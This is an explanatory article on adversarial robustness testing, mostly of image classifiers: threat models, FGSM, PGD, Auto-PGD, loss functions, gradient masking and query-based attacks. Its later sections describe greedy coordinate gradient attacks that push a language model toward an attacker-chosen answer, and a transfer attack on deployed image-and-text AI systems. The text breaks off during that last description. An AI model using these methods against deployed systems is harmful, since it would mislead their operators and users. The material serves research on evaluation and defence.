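# Automated adversarial testing of neural networks: how it works and what it can show

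## What adversarial examples are and what a robustness test measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network get it wrong. A network that recognises a photograph of a cat may label it a truck after a change to the pixels that a person can barely see. Programs can search for such changes automatically. To test how robust a network is, researchers run this search on a set of test images and count the images for which it finds no change that causes an error. Most of the methods and evidence concern image classifiers, but the same idea applies to malware detectors, voice assistants and language models.

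Security is the obvious motive for such tests, since spammers and malware authors gain from a filter's mistakes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds a motive that applies even without an attacker. A system that fails once in a billion random trials has less than a 0.1% chance of failing during a million of them, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case can.

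### How a classifier arrives at an answer

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a score, called a logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The output is a list of ten logits.

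Write gⱼ(x) for the logit of class j on image x. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(gⱼ(x)) / (sum of exp(gₖ(x)) over all classes k)

The loss is a single number that grows as the output gets worse. The most common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct class i. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, that class gets a probability of 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If a change to the image moves the logits to 2.5, 2.7 and 1, the probability falls to 0.41 and the loss rises to 0.89. The answer is now wrong because the second logit is larger than the first.

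Training works with the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image this is a list of 3,072 numbers, each of which gives the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for the cross-entropy loss:

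∇loss = (pᵢ − 1) ∇gᵢ(x) + (sum of pⱼ ∇gⱼ(x) over the wrong classes j)

A small step along this gradient tends to push the correct logit down and the wrong ones up, with most weight on the wrong classes that already have a high probability. But when pᵢ is very close to 1, every term in the formula is close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes whether or not an adversarial example lies nearby.

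### The definition and the perturbation budget

Suppose that the classifier correctly assigns image x to class c. In Croce and Hein's definition, an image z is adversarial for x if it meets these conditions:

- the class with the highest logit on z is not c;
- d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d is a chosen distance;
- z is a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. The size of a change depends on the distance measure. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

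The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the full range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at this budget in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and Croce and Hein used it for most of the CIFAR-10 models in their comparison. For L2 tests on the same images, Croce and Hein used a budget of 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to change a single colour value by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids, or spread it evenly and change every value by about 2.3/255. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, which is far outside the L2 budget. Because each budget allows changes that the other forbids, a robustness figure means little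 unless the distance measure and budget are given with it.

Using a small budget assumes that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. The assumption fails for large budgets. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than always giving the same answer. Even with a small budget, the definition leaves out some changes a real attacker might make, such as rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness to small L∞ or L2 changes does not imply robustness under realistic conditions. They defend the definition by arguing that a network that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail the wider ones, and that the definition is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim of robustness.

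### What the attacker may do and know

The distance and the budget are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they may know, what resources they may use and what their goal is. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer counts as a success, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer. A malware author, for example, needs a targeted attack, because they gain only if the detector labels a malicious file harmless.

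Attacker knowledge is divided mainly into white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, and black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) further separates black-box attackers who receive the logits from those who receive only the top label. It also treats knowledge of the architecture, the training algorithm and the training data as items that a threat model can grant or withhold. It says that a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. It adds that a defence does not improve robustness if it only makes the attacker wait ten seconds for an adversarial example instead of one.

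Researchers generally use white-box attacks to test the worst case. Carlini and colleagues borrow a rule from cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A network that withstood every white-box attack would also withstand every black-box attack within the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

An ordinary robustness test uses a fixed model, which is not retrained between attacks or trained on tampered data, and which always produces the same logits for the same image. If two attacks on the same images give different results, the difference therefore comes entirely from the attacks. An adaptive defence does not meet these conditions because it changes its behaviour in response to the input, past queries or known attacks, so it needs separate treatment. Attacks can also be standard or adaptive. A standard attack uses the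 same settings on every model, which makes it possible to compare many models, while an adaptive attack is designed or altered to counter one particular defence.

### The first demonstrations

Two papers from 2013 set out most of these ideas. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted about a hundred keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file, and distance was the number of keywords added. The attack followed the gradient of the detector's score. With 5 to 10 additions, it almost always got malicious files past a linear detector, which adds up weighted keyword counts. An attacker without the detector did almost as well by using a substitute trained on only 100 files.

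The neural networks in the same experiment looked much more robust because their score was nearly flat across large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, it evaded the networks far more often. This is an early case of obfuscated gradients, or gradient masking, in which gradients are missing, random or misleading, so an attack fails even though adversarial examples exist.

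Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make a classifier output that label. They succeeded on every image they tried, and made one well-known network classify a varied set of photographs as ostriches with changes that are hard to see. On a small network that read handwritten digits, crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5%. Adversarial examples are thus close to ordinary images but rare among the images around them, so finding them takes a directed search.

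### Why measured robustness errs in one direction

An adversarial example is easy to check. Anyone with the model can run it on the altered image, confirm that the answer is wrong and measure the distance from the original. A failed search does not establish that the model is robust. As Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, the attack may instead have been too weak, and the failure looks the same in both cases.

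This is why it helps to keep separate names for three kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Measured robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly after a particular attack. True robust accuracy is the share for which no allowed change whatever causes an error, and it is usually unknown. On the same inputs, they always stand in this order:

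true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images and a model classifies 9,000 of them correctly. One attack finds adversarial examples for 3,000 of the 9,000. A better attack finds them for the same 3,000 and 1,000 more.

| | Images still correct | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9,000 | 90% (clean) | – |
| First attack | 6,000 | 60% (measured robust) | 33% |
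| Better attack | 5,000 | 50% (measured robust) | 44% |

The attack success rate is the share of attack targets on which the attack achieves its goal. The targets here are the 9,000 images that the model classified correctly before any attack, so this column and the one beside it do not add up to 100%. The model is the same in every row, so its true robust accuracy was already at most 50% before anyone ran the better attack, and it may be 45% or zero.

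Ordinary accuracy on a fair sample of images may be too high or too low by chance, and a larger sample shrinks the error. When a test relies on attacks, the error runs in one direction, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They defined a model's adversarial risk as its average loss when every input is the worst one within the budget. Any actual attack finds inputs that are at most that bad, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the true risk. They call the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that attack. More test images do not close this gap, but a better attack narrows it. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's answer, can bound the true risk from above.

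The accuracy measured in a robustness test depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a single CIFAR-10 network, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against several attacks at the 8/255 budget. An attack that took one step along the gradient left 56.1% of the images correctly classified, seven smaller steps left 50.0%, and twenty left 45.8%. Attacks prepared on other networks left between 64.2% and 86.0%. All of these measurements are correct, but only the lowest is a useful guide to the network's true robustness.

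Measured robust accuracy can differ greatly between a weak attack and a strong one. When Uesato and colleagues retested the PixelDefend defence with a stronger attack at the same budget, its robust accuracy fell from 75% to under 10%. Croce and Hein report a larger gap for a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 93.52%, which scored 89.48% under one attack and 0.00% under another.

Such collapses are common. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the evaluations themselves. They replaced the last layer of each defended network so that every test image they used was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then reran the original attack to see whether it would find one. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. Other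 attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, so the sample is a poor guide to how common weak evaluations are in general, but it does show that authors and reviewers can mistake the failure of a weak attack for evidence of a strong defence.

Any robustness figure should come with the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered inputs), because making a model more robust tends to lower it. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones, finds that the newest robust models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy, but that it is still substantial, especially on harder image datasets.

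The error in measured robustness also differs between models, so a comparison of defences can rank them wrongly. Zhang and Xu reported a robust accuracy of 68.7% for their CIFAR-10 defence, against 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. When Croce and Hein ran the same set of attacks on both, the order reversed, with the first falling to 36.45% and the second to 44.04%.

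## How gradient attacks find adversarial examples

A gradient attack searches for an adversarial example by changing the input to raise a loss, checking along the way whether the label switches. The loss can guide the search because it changes gradually, while the label stays the same under most small changes and then switches abruptly. The attack can fail because it doesn't raise the loss effectively or because raising the loss doesn't reliably lead to errors.

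### One step along the gradient

A linear model shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose that a model multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε gets the largest drop in this score by lowering every value that has a positive weight by ε and raising every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score the same way, and the total shift is

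ε × m × n

where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score shifts by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, although each colour value contributes only 0.0003. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the score typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

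Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this calculation. In a neural network the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. The method takes a single step of the full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss(x))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so a colour value moves by ε whether its gradient is large or small. The attack needs only one gradient computation.

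On a linear model with two classes, no other change within the budget does more damage than this step. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of digits. At a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but the images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered digits. On a neural network, the step only approximates the most damaging change, yet at the same budget it made one network misread 89.4% of the MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

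Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but the success of their method, FGSM, does not prove this explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the explanation held in its strict form, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction tends to cross more regions than a random direction does. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner followed the logit of the wrong class along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true,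 because a path made of many short straight pieces may still run nearly straight overall. Even so, the gradient at the original image may no longer point the right way by the end of a full-size step.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one. Despite its name it climbs the loss, which is the same as descending on the negative loss. Mądry and colleagues write the update as

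xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇loss(xᵗ)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed one. Under an L∞ budget the projection treats each colour value separately. Take a value that starts at 0.500, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Its allowed range runs from 0.469 to 0.531. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches the top of the range after four steps, and the projection cancels any further rise. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back down, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make. Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is at most ε.

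The extra steps matter most when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner tested two attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label and could change the image as much as it needed to. FGSM succeeded on 2% of the images, while an early form of PGD, which repeated small steps from the original image, succeeded on 99%.

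Like any method that only follows the gradient uphill, PGD can stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss although a higher point exists elsewhere. Testers therefore start it from a random point within the budget and often run it several times, counting an image as robust only if every run fails.

To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The runs ended at points far apart from one another, but with very similar loss values and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD. They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist, but argued that gradient attacks would have trouble finding them.

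Even if the conjecture holds, restarts can change the result, because a small difference in loss may decide whether the label switches. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the number of steps to 100 lowered the measured robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside tester who combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images. Chance could explain a point or two of that drop with so few images, but hardly all of it.

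Restarts do not always change how models compare. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models with different attention mechanisms, which weigh parts of the input against each other. Using three random starts per image raised the attack success rates, but models with the newer differential attention were still at least as vulnerable as the others.

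### Auto-PGD and the choice of step size

PGD leaves the choice of α to the tester, and a bad choice can hide a weakness. Croce and Hein attacked CIFAR-10 defences by Mustafa and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts, and changed only the step size:

| Measured robust accuracy | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues' model | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
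| Chan and colleagues' model | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% |

The best step size for the first model is the worst for the second, so no fixed value suits both. Croce and Hein's remedy is Auto-PGD, which begins with very long steps and shortens them when progress stalls. Each update has two parts:

z = Π( xᵏ + η · sign(∇loss(xᵏ)) )

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + 0.75 (z − xᵏ) + 0.25 (xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹) )

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second combines three quarters of that step with a quarter of the previous move. This carry-over, called momentum, stops the search from changing direction completely at each of the long early steps. The first step of the search is plain PGD because there is no previous move.

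The step size η starts at 2ε. One such step can carry a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The attack reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

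- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

At step 22, for example, the first condition halves the step size unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects a search that satisfies this 75% rule without making progress, such as one in which the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and falls back on the fourth.

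After halving the step size, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps explore only a small neighbourhood, so it makes sense to take them around the best candidate.

The tester now has to choose only the number of steps, and the schedule adjusts to that number. Croce and Hein found that with more steps, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher, because the attack spends longer exploring widely. In PGD with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a large step count doesn't prove that an attack is strong.

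Auto-PGD was compared with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best version of PGD on 32 of the 43 models. This is a demanding comparison, since a tester would have to run all six versions on each model to find the best one.

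Auto-PGD's typical gain over PGD was small, however. Averaged over the models, Auto-PGD left 54.00% of images correctly classified, and the best single version of PGD left 54.84%. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network the figures were 44.56% and 44.81%, which fits their conjecture that PGD is hard to beat with gradients alone. Auto-PGD's main benefit is avoiding the large errors that a poor step size can cause.

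Auto-PGD does not always beat plain PGD. On Zhang and Xu's defence, plain PGD with the longest step reduced the model's accuracy to 62.52%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 69.36%. Croce and Hein suspect that defences of this kind distort the gradients, so that very long steps work as a partly random search. Their full set of attacks reduced the same model's accuracy much further, to 36.45%, and much of the gap comes from the choice of loss function.

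### When cross-entropy fails

When a network is confident in its answer, the cross-entropy gradient can nearly vanish. An L∞ attack steps by the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic even a tiny gradient would produce a full step. But these attacks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where values smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻⁴⁵ become zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a gradient that small leaves the image unchanged.

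A model's gradient can vanish without the model becoming any more robust. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the model classifies every image, including every adversarial example, as it did before. But the softmax now assigns almost all the probability to one class, which makes the gradient vanish.

This happened with defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network and then trains a second on the probabilities that the first one outputs. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant, such as 100, before the softmax. The second network learns to compensate by producing larger logits, and these stay large in use, when the network skips the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The defence had appeared to cut the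 success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified one of the attacks that had failed on distilled networks. They shrank the logits before the softmax and made two other minor changes. The modified attack made the network output the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of MNIST images. FGSM still failed on distilled networks even with the logits shrunk, and they could not explain why.

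### Losses built on the logits

A more general solution is to leave out the softmax. The margin loss, which researchers also call the Carlini–Wagner or CW loss, compares logits directly:

margin loss = (highest logit among the wrong classes) − (logit of the correct class)

It is positive exactly when the model's answer is wrong, so it tracks the attacker's goal more closely than cross-entropy does. Carlini and Wagner introduced it in a targeted form, which compares the logit of the wanted class with the highest of the others. Their attack also works differently from PGD. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss within it, the attack looks for the smallest change that produces the wanted label, by minimising

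(size of the change) + c × (loss)

and repeats the search with different values of the constant c to find the smallest one that works.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven losses for a gradient attack. Two of them use the same margin formula, one with softmax probabilities and the other with logits, so comparing them isolates the effect of the softmax. On MNIST, with the hardest wrong label as the target, the attack succeeded on every image when it used logits. With probabilities, it succeeded on between 18% and 53% of images, depending on how it kept pixel values between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but needed changes roughly a quarter larger than the margin loss with logits did.

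Carlini and Wagner attribute the problem to the constant c. The gradient of a loss based on probabilities averaged about one millionth around the original image but was about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the attack stops limiting the size of the change. With the margin loss on logits, their attack found adversarial examples for every image they tried on defensively distilled networks.

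The margin loss still grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle disable it too. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence by dividing one difference of logits by another:

DLR = − (correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Take a model that gives the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), where the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 has these effects in 32-bit arithmetic:

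| | Logits (5, 3, 1, 0) | Logits (500, 300, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.86 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.15 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | usable | exactly 0 |
| Margin loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the second column, the strongest wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, far too small for the computer to represent. The DLR loss and its gradient stay the same because the factor of 100 is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

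For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It is −1 when the second- and third-highest logits are equal, and 0 when the second-highest equals the highest. Increasing the loss favours images for which one wrong class has a higher logit than the other wrong classes and is close to the correct class. The targeted version uses the target class's logit in the numerator and replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without that replacement, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target class had the third-highest logit.

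Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran the attack with the cross-entropy loss and 100 steps on 1,000 images, first on the original model and then on copies with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. All four versions make the same predictions. On the original, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and the attack lowered accuracy only a little. Dividing the logits alone restored the gradients and sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy.

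In a separate run on the whole test set, the model's accuracy on clean images was 81.30%. Auto-PGD and all six versions of PGD each reduced it to exactly 78.94% when they used cross-entropy. The step size made no difference because the attacks hardly changed the images. With the margin loss, the same methods reduced accuracy to between 40% and 42.3%.

The DLR loss did worse than the margin loss on this model, leaving at least 44% and, with short steps, as much as 57%. Over all 43 models it was the safer choice, because its results were never more than 5 percentage points worse than the margin loss's, while the margin loss was up to 21 points worse on some models. Auto-PGD left an average of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Changing the loss therefore lowered the average by about five points, while replacing the best single version of PGD with Auto-PGD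 lowered it by about one. The choice of loss made little difference on the models trained for L2 robustness.

Cross-entropy remains useful against defences that add randomness to the model. An image that barely crosses into the wrong class may be classified correctly on the next run, so it helps that cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the label has switched. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, includes Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and DLR. No choice of loss helps much when the model's output changes abruptly between similar images, because the gradient then contains little information about nearby images.

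### The budget and the loss curve

The choice of perturbation budget can also decide which models look robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of grey images of clothing. One version saw only ordinary images. The other two went through adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data, with PGD budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule then attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD, a step size of ε/4 and three random starts:

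| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD examples, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD examples, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks look almost equally robust at the smaller budget, but the network trained with that budget loses nearly all its robustness at the larger one.

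Durgule also recorded the loss and the gradient at every step to see whether the course of an attack indicates robustness. The average loss of the two adversarially trained networks followed similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones, since the networks' robust accuracies differ by 60 points. But that difference appears only at a budget of 0.2. The curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differ by about two points, so similar curves are expected. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker claim that a loss curve at one budget does not predict robustness at another.

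Durgule measured how closely successive gradients pointed the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the two were almost equally robust at the attack's budget. The alignment of successive gradients is therefore a poor sign of robustness, at least for this one small network. Durgule did not vary the number or size of the steps, so Croce and Hein's comparison remains the better guide to those settings.

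### From pixels to text

An attack cannot change text in arbitrarily small steps, because a language model reads text as a sequence of word pieces from a fixed list. It can still use gradients to decide which pieces to replace. Papernot and colleagues' attack on images similarly ranks pixels by their gradients, changes the most promising ones and repeats. The best-known method for text is greedy coordinate gradient. The model represents each word piece as a list of numbers, and the attack uses the gradient with respect to those numbers to estimate how each possible replacement at each position would change the loss. The loss usually measures how unlikely the model is to produce an answer that the attacker has chosen, so the attacker wants a lower loss. The estimate is rough because replacing a piece is a large change, so the attack uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model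 on a sample of the highest-ranked replacements, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process with the new text.

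## Search without gradients: queries, transfer and fuzzing

A tester may not have access to a model's gradients because it runs on someone else's server, or the gradients may be misleading. The search can then rely on the model's outputs, use the gradients of a different model, or make random changes to the input and keep those that produce new activity inside the network.

### Searching with scores

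A tester who cannot compute the gradient can estimate it by raising one colour value slightly, querying the model again and recording how much the loss changes. Estimating the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image this way takes 3,072 extra queries, one for each colour value. Random sampling reduces this number, but Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, point out that gradient masking also defeats these attacks. If the loss is flat around the image, the measured differences are as uninformative as the gradient.

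Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It makes large random changes to small parts of the image and keeps the ones that help. It needs the model's score for each class, from which it computes the margin loss. Under an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colours up or down by the full ε, at random.
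2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, toss a coin and set every pixel in the square to its original value plus ε or minus ε.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin loss has risen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Stop if the label is wrong or the queries have run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as step sizes shrink in a gradient attack. In the ImageNet tests under an L∞ budget, the first squares covered 5% of the pixels, and in a run of 10,000 queries this share halved at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the side of the square falls from 50 pixels to 3. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels, so the attack picks two windows, removes the change from one and uses the freed budget to change the other.

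Squares suit the attack because many image networks are convolutional, which means they slide small square filters across the picture. A change affects a filter most when it fills the filter's field of view. Suppose the attacker may change 36 pixels and the filters are 3 by 3. A 6-by-6 square fills 16 filter positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle fills 14, and scattered pixels may fill none. Tests on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, support this. With scattered pixels and a separate coin toss for each value, the attack needed 401 queries on average. Squares reduced this to 153, and one coin toss per colour for the whole square reduced it to 73.

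Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and a limit of 10,000 queries. SignHunter was the closest rival in average queries:

| Network | Square Attack: failures | Square Attack: average queries | Square Attack: median queries | SignHunter: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 471 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 129 |
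| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 95 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. These networks were trained in the ordinary way, so they have little robustness to measure.

Query counts cover only successful attacks, so an attack that also succeeds on hard images can look slower than one that fails on them. In the L2 test on ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 616 queries and another attack, SimBA, averaged 582, but SimBA failed on 12.7% of the images and Square Attack on only 0.7%. On the images that all the compared attacks broke, Square Attack needed 287 queries and SimBA 563.

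Square Attack is most useful where gradients are unreliable. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network for L∞ robustness, and gradient masking makes it appear more robust to L2 changes under PGD than it is. At an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random restarts left 36.0% of images correctly classified, while a single run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries left 2.4%. Square Attack uses less information than PGD and should not do better, so a result like this suggests that the gradients are unreliable. AutoAttack includes Square Attack alongside its gradient attacks.

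Robust networks with usable gradients take far more queries to attack. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the network trained by Mądry and colleagues to 88.25%, almost matching the best white-box result of 88.13%, at the L∞ limit of 0.3 used in training. The attack used 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or up to a million queries per image.

### Searching with labels alone

Square Attack can't tell which patches help if the scores don't change. A service might round its probabilities, so that a confident answer shows 1.00 before and after almost every patch, or it might return only the top label. The attacker then learns only whether the answer to each query is wrong.

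Label-only attacks start from an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a photograph of something else, and move it towards the original while keeping the label different. Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, does this by a random walk. Each step moves the image slightly in a random direction, keeping it about the same distance from the original, and then a little closer. If the label still differs from the original's, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise, it tries another direction.

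HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, uses its queries more systematically. It searches the straight line between the misclassified image and the original for the point where the label switches. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate that point to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then tries many small random changes to the image at that point and records which ones produce a wrong label. It reverses the sign of the changes that left the label correct, then averages them all to estimate which direction leads into the misclassified region. It takes a step in that direction, searches the line from the new point to the original, and repeats the process.

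Each query returns only a yes or a no, so most queries go into the averaging, and label-only attacks generally need many more queries than attacks that use scores. They also try to minimize the change to the image instead of keeping it within a fixed limit, ε. To measure robust accuracy, the tester counts an attack as successful only if its final change is no larger than ε.

### Borrowing another model's gradients

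A transfer attack needs no queries to the target during the search. The attacker makes an adversarial example using a substitute model whose weights they have, then submits it to the target. This works when both models respond to the same features of an image, which is more likely if they learned similar tasks from similar data. Attackers improve their chances by attacking several substitutes at once and by slightly distorting the image at random during the search, so that the adversarial change does not depend on the details of one network.

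Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested how well this works on deployed systems that accept both images and text. Their substitutes were public CLIP models, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that matching pairs end up close together. They chose a target image or phrase and used ordinary PGD to solve

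maximise the sum of Sim(f(x), f(target)) over all substitutes f, with d(x, original) ≤ ε

where Sim measures how closely two embeddings point the same way and d is the L∞ distance. The attack ran for 15,000 steps, usually with a budget of 8/255. They deliberately used no new method, in order to show what an attacker could achieve at the least.

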